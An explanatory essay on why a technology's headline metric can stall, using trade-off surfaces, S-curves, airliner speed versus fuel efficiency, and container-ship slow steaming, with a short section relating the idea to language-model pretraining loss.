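# When a technology's headline metric goes flat because engineering effort has moved elsewhere

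## What a flat metric can mean

An airliner delivered today cruises at roughly 900 kilometres an hour, about as fast as the jets of the 1960s, but it uses much less fuel per passenger.

A technology's headline metric is the single number outsiders usually use to judge its progress. Airliners have speed, chips long had clock rate, digital cameras had the megapixel count, and large language models have pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Such a number sometimes stops improving for years. One possible reason is a performance ceiling, a level that more effort of the same kind cannot pass, or can pass only at a prohibitive cost. Another is redirected effort, which means producers have shifted money, staff and design choices toward improving a different attribute. A chart of the metric looks the same either way, but a metric at its ceiling will stay there until someone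 finds a different approach, whereas a neglected metric may start to improve again soon after producers return to it.

### The trade-off surface

Engineers almost never maximise one number, because more of one attribute usually means less of another. The trade-off surface is the set of best combinations of attributes that they can build at a given date and cost. Coccia (2018) explains in *Measurement of the Evolution of Technology* that designers can choose any point on the surface and do so according to what users need. An advance in the state of the art pushes the surface outward, so designers can improve one attribute without giving up any other. Some of the early work on the idea came from the RAND Corporation, including *Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1972), a study of aircraft turbine engines. Analysts have since fitted such surfaces to data on products including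 clipper ships and power transistors.

An invented product shows how this can hide progress. Take a delivery drone with two attributes that matter, payload in kilograms and range in kilometres, and suppose that the press reports only payload. In the first year the best possible drones satisfy

$$\left(\frac{\text{payload}}{15}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{range}}{15}\right)^2 = 1$$

which is a two-attribute case of the curved surfaces in Coccia's survey. At one extreme a drone lifts 15 kg and goes nowhere; at the other it flies 15 km empty. The manufacturer sells a model in between, which carries 12 kg for 9 km.

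Ten years later, better motors and batteries have moved the surface outward by a third in every direction, so both 15s in the formula are now 20s. The manufacturer can use that improvement in several ways.

| Design | Payload (kg) | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Original drone | 12 | 9 |
| Advance shared equally | 16 | 12 |
| Advance spent on payload | 17.9 | 9 |
| Advance spent on range | 12 | 16 |

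If customers want longer routes, the manufacturer will build the version with 78 percent more range and the same payload. Anyone who follows only payload, the headline metric, will see no change over the ten years.

The manufacturer's choice depends on the exchange rate, which is how much of one attribute a designer must give up to gain a unit of another at a given date. On the original surface, adding a thirteenth kilogram of payload reduces range by 1.5 km, a fourteenth by 2.1 km, and a fifteenth by the remaining 5.4 km. The surface bulges outward because each additional unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the other. The outward move also changes the rate. For the new drone with its 16 km of range, the thirteenth kilogram reduces range by only 0.8 km, so a decade of neglecting payload has reduced the range a designer must give up to increase it.

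Disposable diapers followed a similar pattern, according to *Technology Dynamics*, which Murray (2008) presented to business students at MIT. Early diapers could absorb more only by becoming much bulkier, which was a problem both on the shop shelf and on the baby. In 1974 manufacturers introduced super-absorbent polymers, which let a diaper absorb more for its size. By the 2000s much of the progress had gone into reducing size, and diapers were another 60 percent smaller.

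We can't tell from the drone that carries 12 kg for 16 km how much it could have been designed to carry, and this matters for forecasts. The same drone would also sit on the surface if engineers had worked only on range, stretching the surface along that axis from 15 km to 26.7 km while the maximum payload stayed at 15 kg. With the evenly expanded surface, the manufacturer could offer a 16 kg payload in its next model by choosing a different design. With the stretched surface, no design could carry 16 kg until somebody did the skipped research. A shift in research may therefore take longer to reverse than a shift in design choices, which is quick to undo.

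### Progress against effort and progress against time

People who call a technology mature often have an S-curve in mind, on which performance rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The management consultant Foster popularized the curve in *Innovation* (1986), which plots performance against cumulative effort, not time. Murray's lecture gives the usual reasons for the shape. At the start, researchers know little and most experiments fail. Once they have settled on an overall design, the problems become narrower and each unit of effort yields more progress. Eventually, the physical limits of that design slow further improvement.

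Her main example is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in softer plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and elsewhere spent about 100 person-years on better ways of making it from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. Between 1958 and 1972 they spent another 70 person-years and got little for it. Annual effort had hardly dropped, from about 5.6 person-years to 5, so a loss of interest cannot explain the slowdown. Steady effort with little improvement is the sign of a performance ceiling. This ceiling applied only to naphthalene, since a pound of a different raw material, orthoxylene, gives 1.4 pounds of phthalic anhydride, compared with 1.2 from naphthalene.

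Without the person-years, nobody could have drawn that conclusion. Progress per year is the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{\text{progress}}{\text{year}} = \frac{\text{progress}}{\text{unit of effort}} \times \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{year}}$$

A plot of a metric against calendar years shows how fast it improved, but not how much effort that took. Suppose a metric that used to gain 10 points a year now gains 2. If the industry still puts in 100 engineer-years annually, the gain per engineer-year has fallen from 0.1 points to 0.02, and the technology is probably close to a ceiling. If the industry has cut its effort to 20 engineer-years, each one still yields 0.1 points, and the technology has not become harder to improve. Both cases produce the same curve, so you can't tell them apart from the curve alone.

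A straight line on a plot against time can mislead as well. Murray cites Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives, in which the density of stored data rose by a steady 34 percent a year from 1970 to 1989. The same data plotted against engineering effort showed improvement speeding up. Introductory accounts of the S-curve often don't distinguish between time and effort. Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, for instance, says the horizontal axis "could be time, resource investment or similar".

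People plot S-curves against time because effort is hard to measure. Around 2000, approvals of new drugs in the United States were falling while research budgets climbed, and the industry talked of a productivity crisis. In her lecture, Murray questions both halves of this comparison. Approvals had been unusually high in the 1990s, partly because regulators were clearing a backlog, so the later fall may have been a return to trend. Much of the growth in spending came from rising prices for biomedical research. She regards the S-curve as a way to start a discussion and not as a "scientific reality". She also suggests drawing a separate curve for each attribute, since performance has many dimensions. This connects the S-curve to the trade-off surface, because separate curves for payload and range would have correctly shown how the drone changed.

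### Causes of a flat stretch

A ceiling and a redirection are not the only candidates. A headline metric can go flat for any of these reasons:

- A physical limit caps the approach in use, as the power of the wind capped the sailing ship.
- Costs rise until the next gain is not worth its price. Cost can also hold back a better method that engineers already know. Orthoxylene was about 20 percent dearer than naphthalene until the early 1960s, which cancelled its advantage.
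- Buyers have enough. Christensen and Rosenbloom (2014), in *Explaining the Attacker's Advantage*, point out that technologists may improve a product faster than its established market demands, and past that point further gains earn the producer little.
- A rule stands in the way. A law or an agreement among producers may cap the metric itself. It may also set a standard for something else, such as exhaust emissions, that engineers can meet only by giving up some of the metric.
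- Producers redirect their effort because another attribute now pays better.
- Producers decide to wait, although they could go further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal of this kind from OpenAI's chief scientist. AI laboratories would set limits on pretraining loss and other measures, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If a government made the same limits compulsory, they would be a rule.

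Several of these causes can act together, and one can lead to another. A drone manufacturer that has already reached 14 kg on the original surface must give up all its remaining range to gain one more kilogram, so it will very likely work on range instead. In that case, a nearby limit has caused the shift in effort. A change in what buyers want could push the manufacturer toward range at the same time. For most real technologies, it therefore makes sense to ask how much of a slowdown each cause explains. Answering that takes evidence from outside the headline metric, above all on where the effort went.

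### Terms for AI models

Pretraining is the first, general stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token of text (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions on text held out of the training data; lower is better, and researchers also report it as log-perplexity or as bits per byte. A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. Post-training is all later training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This kind of reinforcement learning produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

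The loss is simple to calculate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39, and at one in two the loss would be 0.69. The same quantity measures compression. With a suitable code, a token of probability one in four takes two bits to store, and a token of probability one in two takes one bit. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Nobody's next word is fully predictable,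 so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. The value of this floor is unknown.

Loss figures vary with the test text and with the tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, names this as an obstacle to comparing different developers' models. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of post-training. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The category "reasoning model" is itself somewhat imprecise. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists several changes that arrived within the same few months: more computing at inference,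 heavier reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, plotted the figures against release date and found that they fell slowly from 2022 through 2025 and much faster afterwards. Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would come closer to Foster's curve, though it would still leave out researchers' work on data and algorithms. The choice of axis could change the shape of the plot considerably, because compute does not rise steadily over time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI trained the newer model on less compute than its predecessor because it had focused on scaling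 up post-training.

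## Airliners: the same cruise speed on much less fuel

Propeller airliners tripled their cruise speed in about twenty years, from 100 knots to 300, and the first jets reached about 450 at the end of the 1950s. These figures come from *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments*, part of a 1999 report on aviation by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Cruise speeds then almost stopped rising. Most jets of the 1990s averaged about 500 knots (926 km/h), and the IPCC expected little increase over the next fifty years, citing physical limits and cost.

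Engineers usually give cruise speed as a Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At 12 km, sound travels at about 1,060 km/h, so 450 knots is roughly Mach 0.78 and 500 knots is Mach 0.87. Some comparisons show a small decline in cruise speed. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* lists the specified speed of the Boeing 707 as 525 knots (Mach 0.87 to 0.92, depending on altitude), against 480 to 510 knots for the airliners of 2009. The disagreement with the IPCC probably comes from comparing specified speeds with averages, and the change is small either way.

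The cruise speeds of individual models have also stayed within a narrow range. According to MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85*, the Boeing 747 cruised at Mach 0.85 in 1970, and modern airliners, including the Airbus A350, cruise between Mach 0.78 and 0.85. Hepperle's *The Sonic Cruiser* (2002) lists the 767 at Mach 0.80 and the 777 at Mach 0.82. The 787 cruises at Mach 0.85, according to The NESS (2017).

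### How much less fuel

New jets delivered in 2008 burned about half as much fuel as those of 1960. Rutherford and Zeinali (2009), in *Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft, 1960 to 2008*, a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), found a fall of 51 percent both per seat-kilometre, which counts passengers only, and per tonne-kilometre, which counts passengers and freight. The yearly gains were very uneven:

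| Yearly gain | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per seat-km | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Per tonne-km | 3.6% | −0.1% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

These figures are modelled. Rutherford and Zeinali matched about 25,000 delivered aircraft to 96 types in Piano-X, an aircraft performance database. The software simulated each type flying fully loaded over its design range, the longest distance it can cover with that load. They then weighted the results by deliveries and expected use. Earlier studies without such weights found bigger improvements. A Rolls-Royce analysis that the IPCC made famous put the fall at 70 percent by 1997, but it started from the Comet 4, a jet that used an unusually large amount of fuel and sold only 76 copies.

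Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, updated the work for the ICCT using a later version of the software, Piano 5.3. They simulated typical airline distances with typically filled cabins and counted all fuel from gate to gate. They found that fuel per tonne-kilometre fell by 43 percent between 1970 and 2024, or about 1 percent a year. Because the method changed, these figures can't be joined to the 2009 series. Starting in 1970 also makes the past look unusually efficient, because the 747, then the most efficient jet, made up almost 40 percent of deliveries that year, as Zheng and Rutherford (2020) point out in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*.

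Fuel burn fell fastest in the decades when manufacturers introduced new designs: the 747 around 1970, then the 757, 767 and A320 in the 1980s. Fuel was cheap from 1987 to 2004, and Rutherford and Zeinali suggest that manufacturers used a growing share of their technical gains to improve range, speed, cargo space and cabin comfort. So manufacturers, who had put fuel burn ahead of speed, neglected fuel burn at times too.

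### Why the next hundredth of Mach costs more

In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight $W$ and thrust equals drag. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio $L/D$ of 16 therefore needs one unit of thrust for every 16 units of weight. Its engines have a specific fuel consumption $c$, the weight of fuel they burn per hour for each unit of thrust. Fuel per hour is then $cW/(L/D)$, and since the aircraft covers a distance $V$ in that hour,

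$$\text{fuel per kilometre} = \frac{c\,W}{V\,(L/D)}$$

The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each kilometre takes slightly less than the one before. Adding up the whole cruise gives the Bréguet range equation:

$$R = \frac{V}{c}\cdot\frac{L}{D}\cdot\ln\frac{W_{\text{start}}}{W_{\text{end}}}$$

Hepperle, an aerodynamicist at the German research centre DLR, estimated these quantities for the Sonic Cruiser, a very fast airliner that Boeing proposed in 2001. At Mach 0.98 it would fly at 1,041 km/h with a fuel consumption of 0.667 per hour and a lift-to-drag ratio of 15 to 16. It would weigh 231 tonnes at take-off, including 89 tonnes of fuel. With the higher ratio, and no fuel held in reserve, the equation gives a range of about 12,150 km, or 6,560 nautical miles. Hepperle called 6,500 nautical miles "just reachable", while Boeing had first advertised more than 9,000.

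Since $V$ is in the numerator, flying faster would save fuel per kilometre if nothing else changed. But air speeds up as it passes over a wing, and some of it moves faster than sound well before the aircraft reaches Mach 1. Shock waves then form and add a resistance called wave drag, which lowers $L/D$.

On Hepperle's version of the aircraft, drag was climbing steeply by Mach 0.94. An extra 0.01 Mach there adds about 0.001 to a drag coefficient of roughly 0.03. That is about 3 percent more drag for 1 percent more speed, which by the formula above means about 2 percent more fuel per kilometre. At lower speeds the drag curve is nearly flat, so an extra 0.01 Mach increases fuel use only a little. Past Mach 0.94 the curve gets steeper, so the next 0.01 Mach increases fuel use by more than 2 percent.

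Designers can delay the drag rise to higher speeds by making the wings thinner or sweeping them further back. Hepperle's outer wing was only 5 percent as thick as it was wide from front to back, and would have needed materials such as titanium and composites to be stiff enough. Sweep also adds size, weight and cost. MIT professor Mark Drela notes that the 707's wings were swept at 35 degrees and the 777's at 31.6.

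Drela's main explanation is the engine. A modern high-bypass engine has a large front fan that sends most of the air around the turbine, so it produces the same thrust by moving more air more slowly. This saves a lot of fuel, but the engine is most efficient at a lower flight speed than the narrow engines of the 1960s. The drone manufacturer in the previous section found that ten years of general progress had made payload easier to add, whereas the technology that saved airliners the most fuel increased the fuel penalty for flying faster.

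Airliners can fly faster than Mach 0.85, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. But around Mach 0.85, the extra fuel needed for each gain in speed rises quickly, and whether that fuel is too expensive depends on what airlines will pay to save time.

### What an airline pays for a minute

Airlines make this choice on every flight. They give the flight computer a number called the cost index, which Roberson, a Boeing safety pilot, defines as

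$$\text{cost index} = \frac{\text{cost of time (dollars per hour)}}{\text{cost of fuel (cents per pound)}}$$

The cost of time covers expenses that rise with hours flown, such as crew pay and maintenance. At an index of zero, the computer sets the speed that burns the least fuel, and at higher values it sets a faster speed.

An airliner can fly slightly faster than its most economical speed without burning much more fuel. According to the software firm OpenAirlines, the traditional long-range cruise speed is 3 to 5 percent faster and reduces the distance flown per kilogram of fuel by 1 percent. The ICCT studies simulate their aircraft at this speed. Suppose that a cruise of 3,000 nautical miles takes 6.3 hours and 30 tonnes of fuel at the most economical speed. Flying 4 percent faster saves 14.5 minutes and burns about 300 kg more, or 21 kg for each minute saved. With fuel at 80 cents a kilogram,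 the airline gains if an hour of its aircraft's time is worth more than $1,000. If the price of fuel doubles, the hour has to be worth $2,000.

### The Sonic Cruiser

In 2001 and 2002 Boeing offered its customers a much larger version of this choice. It announced the Sonic Cruiser in March 2001, as it shelved plans for a bigger 747. Boeing (2001) promised speeds of up to Mach 0.98, 15 to 20 percent faster than existing airliners. The aircraft would carry about 225 people between cities without a change at a hub. The heads of American Airlines and Virgin Atlantic praised the idea, and Virgin's Richard Branson expected to order three to six.

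The amount of extra fuel needed for the higher speed was disputed from the start. In April 2001 Boeing conceded that consumption would be a "little bit higher" with adapted 777 engines, as Norris reported in the trade magazine Flight International. Boeing's vice chairman, Harry Stonecipher, then told a British newspaper that the aircraft would burn up to 35 percent more fuel than others. According to Flight International, Boeing said this was wrong and that baseline consumption would be close to that of existing large twin-engine jets, but admitted that sustained high-speed flight could take as much as 20 percent more. By July 2002 Boeing was promising that the aircraft would use about the same amount of fuel per passenger as those jets.

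Airbus, which was selling the giant A380 and had good reason to disparage the project, gave higher figures that varied just as much. Its commercial chief, John Leahy, said that an airliner designed for Mach 0.95 would burn "almost half" as much fuel again in the cruise. Its marketing vice president told Flight International that the aircraft would use 20 percent more fuel per seat than current 300-seat aircraft and cost 20 to 25 percent more to operate. Aviation Strategy's *Boeing refines its Sonic Cruiser message* (2001) quotes an Airbus calculation of 35 percent, and a Stanford case study, also called *The Sonic Cruiser*, gives Airbus's figure as 40 percent.

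Part of the spread comes from different yardsticks. Leahy counted only the cruise, where the penalty is greatest, while Boeing compared an aircraft full of new technology with older ones that lacked it. The fairest comparison arrived in late 2002, when Boeing offered airlines a second design with the same new structures and systems. This was the Super Efficient Airplane, which had begun as a reference model for judging the Sonic Cruiser. It would fly at ordinary speed and burn about 10 percent less fuel than the Sonic Cruiser, and 17 to 20 percent less per passenger than a 767-300, as Norris reported. Both designs were to seat 200 to 250 people, so if the 10 percent also holds per passenger, Boeing's figures imply the following:

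| Design | Cruise speed | Fuel per passenger (767-300 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 767-300 | ordinary | 100 |
| Sonic Cruiser | 15–20% faster | 89–92 |
| Super Efficient | ordinary | 80–83 |

Boeing could use the whole advance to save fuel, or use roughly half of it to save fuel and the rest to fly faster. Hepperle calculated that the Sonic Cruiser would cut the cruise time over 3,000 nautical miles from 6.3 hours to 5.3. If the Super Efficient burned 30 tonnes on that trip, the Sonic Cruiser would burn 33.3. The extra fuel comes to 56 kg for each minute saved, more than twice as much as in the long-range cruise example. At 80 cents a kilogram, saving the hour would cost almost $2,700.

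Boeing answered that a faster aircraft earns more. According to Field, it argued that savings on crews and aircraft would help offset the fuel bill. In the Stanford case study, the programme's head, Walt Gillette, says cutting five hours from a London–Singapore round trip would let an airline carry 25 percent more people a year. Leahy replied that on medium-length routes an airliner spends much of its time climbing and descending, when the speed advantage disappears. Hepperle agreed that airlines would save the full hour only if the aircraft also climbed and descended faster than other traffic.

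Air travel slumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Boeing's managers still called the Sonic Cruiser their top priority, but they dropped the 2006 target for putting it into service. Norris later wrote that airlines came to see the cheaper aircraft as a lifeline, and that British Airways was among those arguing for efficiency over speed. At a meeting in October 2002, no airline rated the cruise speed of Mach 0.96 to 0.98 highly. Boeing shelved the design on 20 December, according to Aerospaceweb's page *Sonic Cruiser*.

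There are signs that the Sonic Cruiser was in trouble before the September 11 attacks, although Flight International credits their aftermath with shifting airlines' interest from speed to cost. American, United, Cathay Pacific and Singapore Airlines all worried about its operating costs in the first weeks after Boeing announced it, and by the summer of 2001 Airbus was hearing that airlines most wanted a new aircraft that cost 10 to 15 percent less to run. The slump after the attacks hastened the decision to drop the Sonic Cruiser. Airlines also rejected the extra speed while fuel was still cheap by historical standards. Their early enthusiasm had cost them nothing and came before they were offered the fuel-saving alternative.

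The Super Efficient became the 7E7 and then the 787. Boeing advertised it as using 20 percent less fuel than other medium-sized jets, according to the Associated Press' *Boeing lets it ride on new 7E7 plane*. Rutherford and Zeinali expected little or no saving per seat on routes that the 767-300ER had flown, because Boeing had also designed the new aircraft for more speed, range and cargo capacity.

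### When airlines bought speed with fuel

Fifty years earlier the industry had made the opposite choice. *Fuel efficiency of commercial aircraft* (Peeters, Middel and Hoolhorst, 2005), a report from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, compared four of the last large piston-engined airliners with seven jets. It used the longest distance each aircraft could fly with its maximum payload and assumed that the aircraft burned all the fuel on board. By this measure, the piston airliners were about as efficient per seat as the average jet of 2005, and at least twice as efficient as the first jets.

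In their data for the densest seating, the piston-engined Lockheed L-1649A of 1956 used 20.5 grams of fuel per seat-kilometre, the Boeing 707-320 of 1959 used 50.5, and the 777-200 of 1995 used 20.8. The method slightly overstates the fuel use of piston aircraft, which often carried three hours of reserve fuel that they would not normally burn.

Airlines bought the jets anyway, because they cruised 40 to 80 percent faster. Kerosene was also much cheaper than the gasoline used in piston engines, so fuel costs rose less than fuel consumption. Peeters and colleagues were also comparing mature piston airliners with early jets, which still had plenty of room to improve.

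Airlines had given up a great deal of fuel efficiency for speed just before 1960, so part of the improvement measured from that year only recovered what had been lost. Peeters and colleagues found that energy use per seat-kilometre across the whole US fleet fell by 43 percent between 1960 and 2000, but by only 23 percent between 1955 and 2000.

### The stall in fuel efficiency

Fuel burn has now gone flat too. Hameed and Rutherford found that average fuel burn per tonne-kilometre for new aircraft rose by 0.4 percent a year between 2020 and 2024, after falling by 3.5 percent a year in the previous five years. The pandemic contributed by shifting deliveries away from wide-body aircraft. But the main cause, according to the ICCT's *Aircraft efficiency improvements have stalled, stronger standards needed* (2025), is that manufacturers certified fewer than one new type a year after 2020, compared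 with six a year at the peak in the late 1990s.

A new airliner type has typically burned about 15 percent less fuel than the one it replaced. Only four new types entered service from 2020 to 2024, and they made up 1 percent of deliveries. One of the four, the Airbus A321XLR, has extra fuel tanks and a stronger structure for longer flights, which make it less efficient than other recent models.

The ICCT campaigns for stricter emission rules, and its model is somewhat biased towards its explanation. Hameed and Rutherford assume that a type's fuel burn never changes during its production run, so without new types, the average fuel burn they calculate can change only when airlines buy a different mix of old ones. The model may therefore miss small upgrades to existing engines that cut fuel burn by perhaps 2 or 3 percent. Rutherford and Zeinali tested a similar assumption in 2009 by letting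 every type improve by 0.25 percent a year, and it made little difference to the long-run trend.

The other possible explanation is that efficiency is approaching a ceiling. Peeters and colleagues fitted a curve in which gains shrink each decade and the jet fleet matures around 2040. But Hameed and Rutherford cite an engineering assessment that new aircraft could improve by up to 2.2 percent a year until 2034 with technology that would pay for itself. If that is right, the stall comes mostly from decisions not to launch new aircraft, and it will take a long time to reverse. Apart from the 777X, Boeing plans no new type before the mid-2030s, and Airbus does not expect to certify a successor to the A320neo family until after 2035.

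## Ships: speed given up in design and in daily operation

Airliners have kept about the same cruise speed for sixty years, but cargo ships have slowed down. The fastest container ships of the early 1970s sailed at 33 knots (61 km/h). In early 2023 the average was 13.8 knots (26 km/h), according to figures from the shipping association BIMCO reported by the maritime news site gCaptain.

### Why the liner record dates from 1952

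On its maiden voyage in July 1952, the SS United States crossed the Atlantic eastbound in 3 days, 10 hours and 40 minutes, averaging 35.6 knots. No ocean liner has crossed faster since. The ship had reached 38.3 knots in trials, but in regular service it sailed at 30 to 32. The US government paid almost two thirds of the building cost, partly because it wanted a fast troop carrier for wartime.

Aircraft then took the liner's passengers. In 1957, a year before the first transatlantic jet services, airlines for the first time carried more people across the Atlantic than ships did. Jets soon cut the crossing to a few hours. Strikes made the ship unreliable, and its yearly costs rose from $18 million to $26 million while its revenue stayed between $16 million and $20 million. Its owner withdrew it from service in November 1969. A Florida county sank it as an artificial reef on 11 November 2026,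 as NPR's *World's fastest ocean liner is sunk to break another record* (2026) describes.

The speed record for ocean liners has stood for 74 years because shipbuilders almost stopped building liners when travellers in a hurry began to fly. Neither a limit on speed nor a shift in effort from speed to economy explains the flat line.

Container ships make a better test because their market grew. The world fleet's capacity more than doubled between 2008 and 2023, according to *Propulsion trends in container vessels*, a guide from the ship-engine maker MAN Energy Solutions. Falling demand for sea transport therefore can't explain why the ships slowed down over the same period.

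### The 33-knot container ships

In 1968 the American line Sea-Land decided to build the SL-7, a new kind of container ship with a speed of 33 knots. Its engineers designed it in only ten months, according to Sea History (1978). Dutch and German yards built eight in 1972 and 1973. Each had 120,000-horsepower engines and could carry the equivalent of 1,968 twenty-foot containers (TEU). That is 61 horsepower per TEU. Maersk's Triple E ships, which entered service in 2013, carry 18,270 TEU with about 80,000 horsepower, or 4.4 per TEU.

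The oil crisis of 1973 made the SL-7s very expensive to run. In 1981 the US Navy agreed to buy six of them for $207.5 million (MarineLink, *Navy Buys Six SL-7 Sea-Land Containerships In $207.5-Million Contract*, 1981), and it later acquired the other two. The Navy valued speed more than a commercial line did because it wanted to move supplies quickly to distant trouble spots.

Other owners of fast ships looked for ways to use less power. IMarEST (2025), the professional body for marine engineers, describes three-engined container ships converted to reach their required service speed on two engines. The savings repaid the cost of the conversion in under two years.

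### The cube rule

At moderate speeds, most of a ship's resistance $R$ is friction with the water, which grows with the square of the speed $V$. Power is resistance times speed, so

$$P = R \times V \propto V^2 \times V = V^3$$

MAN Energy Solutions' *Basic principles of ship propulsion* calls this the propeller law. Fuel use per hour follows power. Since each mile takes less time at higher speed, fuel per mile grows only with the square of speed. Slowing from 25 knots to 20 therefore has these effects:

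| | 25 knots | 20 knots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per hour | 100 | 51 | −49% |
| Fuel per mile | 100 | 64 | −36% |
| Time at sea | 100 | 125 | +25% |

A slower service also needs more ships. Suppose a line offers one sailing a week on a round trip of 16,800 nautical miles, with two weeks in port. At 25 knots, a ship spends four weeks at sea, so the round trip takes six weeks and the line needs six ships. At 20 knots, it spends five weeks at sea, and the line needs seven. The service's fuel bill still falls by the full 36 percent despite the extra ship, because only one ship sets out each week.

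Whether this pays depends on the price of fuel. A ship of about 8,000 TEU burns roughly 225 tonnes a day at 24 knots and 150 at 21, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Fuel Consumption by Containership Size and Speed*. These figures match the cube rule almost exactly. At 25 knots the ship would burn about 250 tonnes a day, or 7,000 tonnes per round trip, and slowing to 20 would save 2,520 tonnes per trip. The line would save about $550,000 a week with fuel at $220 a tonne, and $1.76 million at $700. It gains if the seventh ship costs less per week than the fuel saved and customers accept the longer wait.

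Going faster raises fuel use per mile by a much larger percentage for a ship than for an ordinary airliner. Under the cube rule, a ship that sails 4 percent faster burns 8 percent more fuel per mile, while an airliner near its most economical speed burns about 1 percent more for the same increase.

### Where the rule fails

At high speed a ship also loses energy by making waves. Engineers estimate this loss from the Froude number, which compares a ship's speed with its length $L$:

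$$Fn = \frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Wave resistance rises sharply once the Froude number passes about 0.16 or 0.17. A ship 400 metres long reaches 0.16 at 20 knots, while an SL-7 at 33 knots was at about 0.32. In MAN's examples, the power a large container ship needs grows as speed to the power of 3.2 at 21 knots and 3.4 at 24 knots. For a much shorter car and passenger ferry, the exponent rises from 3.4 to 4.8 over the same range. At 24 knots, going one percent faster increases the ferry's fuel use per mile by almost 4 percent. Wave resistance sets no fixed speed limit, but each extra knot requires a larger increase in power than the last, and the sharp rise begins at lower speeds for shorter ships.

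At low speed the rule exaggerates the savings. Adland, Cariou and Wolff, in *Optimal ship speed and the cubic law revisited*, studied 16 crude-oil tankers and found that the cube rule held only near the design speed. At the speeds the tankers usually sailed, fuel use was less sensitive to speed. Psaraftis and Lagouvardou (2023), in *Ship speed vs power or fuel consumption*, warn that regressions of this kind have pitfalls and can mislead policymakers. But figures for a loaded bulk carrier from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF point the same way:

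| Speed (knots) | Fuel per nautical mile (kg) | Cube rule, starting from 15 knots (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 180 | 180 |
| 12.5 | 155 | 125 |
| 10 | 145 | 80 |
| 9 | 137.5 | 65 |

Below about 9 knots, this ship would burn more fuel per mile if it slowed down further. One likely reason is that a ship uses electricity every hour it is at sea, so a slower voyage uses more.

### Slow steaming after 2008

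Marine fuel in Rotterdam rose from $220 a tonne in January 2007 to more than $700 in July 2008, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Slow steaming in container shipping*. Container lines responded by sailing well below their ships' maximum speed, a practice known as slow steaming. Maersk's slow-steaming speed was about 18 knots.

Slow steaming lasted partly because the financial crisis had left the lines with too many ships. In the example above, slowing down puts a seventh ship to work, and a ship that would otherwise sit idle costs little extra to use. The practice kept spreading even though the crisis had pushed the price of fuel below $200 by December 2008, and by 2010 nearly all the global lines were doing it. Fuel then returned to between $400 and $700 for most of the next decade, which kept the savings large. Customers asked for shorter voyages, but the lines had no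 plans to speed up.

Average speeds across all types of shipping have fallen by 10 percent since 2008, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Under the rule of thumb in *Speed management*, from the UN's International Maritime Organization, that reduction saves about 19 percent of the fuel for a voyage. The IEA credits slow steaming with two thirds of the efficiency gains since 2008 and names larger ships as the other main factor.

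Over a longer period, size has mattered more. In 1972 the container ship Selandia carried 2,272 TEU at 28 knots and burned 300 tonnes of fuel a day. MAN reports that a modern ship with 20,000 TEU burns less than half as much at 18 knots. That is less than a tenth of the fuel per container-mile. By the cube rule, the lower speed accounts for a factor of about 2.4, which leaves a factor of almost 5 for larger hulls, better engines and other improvements.

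### Operating speed and design speed

A shipping line can change its ships' operating speed within days. Design speed, for which naval architects shape the hull and choose the engine, normally stays fixed for a ship's life of about 25 years. According to DNV's *The evolution of ship design*, until the early 2000s shipyards designed about 95 percent of ships to perform best at a single speed and depth in the water. A ship designed this way for 25 knots therefore performs less well at 18.

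Just before the crisis, lines were still ordering fast ships. The Emma Maersk, launched in 2006, could do 25.5 knots. The same year Maersk began receiving a series of seven smaller ships designed for 29 knots, and it later laid up five of them in a Scottish loch. After 2008 the design speed of new large container ships fell from 25–27 knots to 20–22. Many of those delivered in the past decade sail 3 or 4 knots slower still. Lower speeds let designers make hulls fuller, so a ship of the same length can carry more containers.

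Many owners still ask for a powerful engine so that their ships can catch up after delays. But a ship built for 21 knots would need about 90 percent more power to reach 26. As slower ships replace older ones, the fleet loses the ability to return to its former speeds, even though shipyards still know how to build faster ships.

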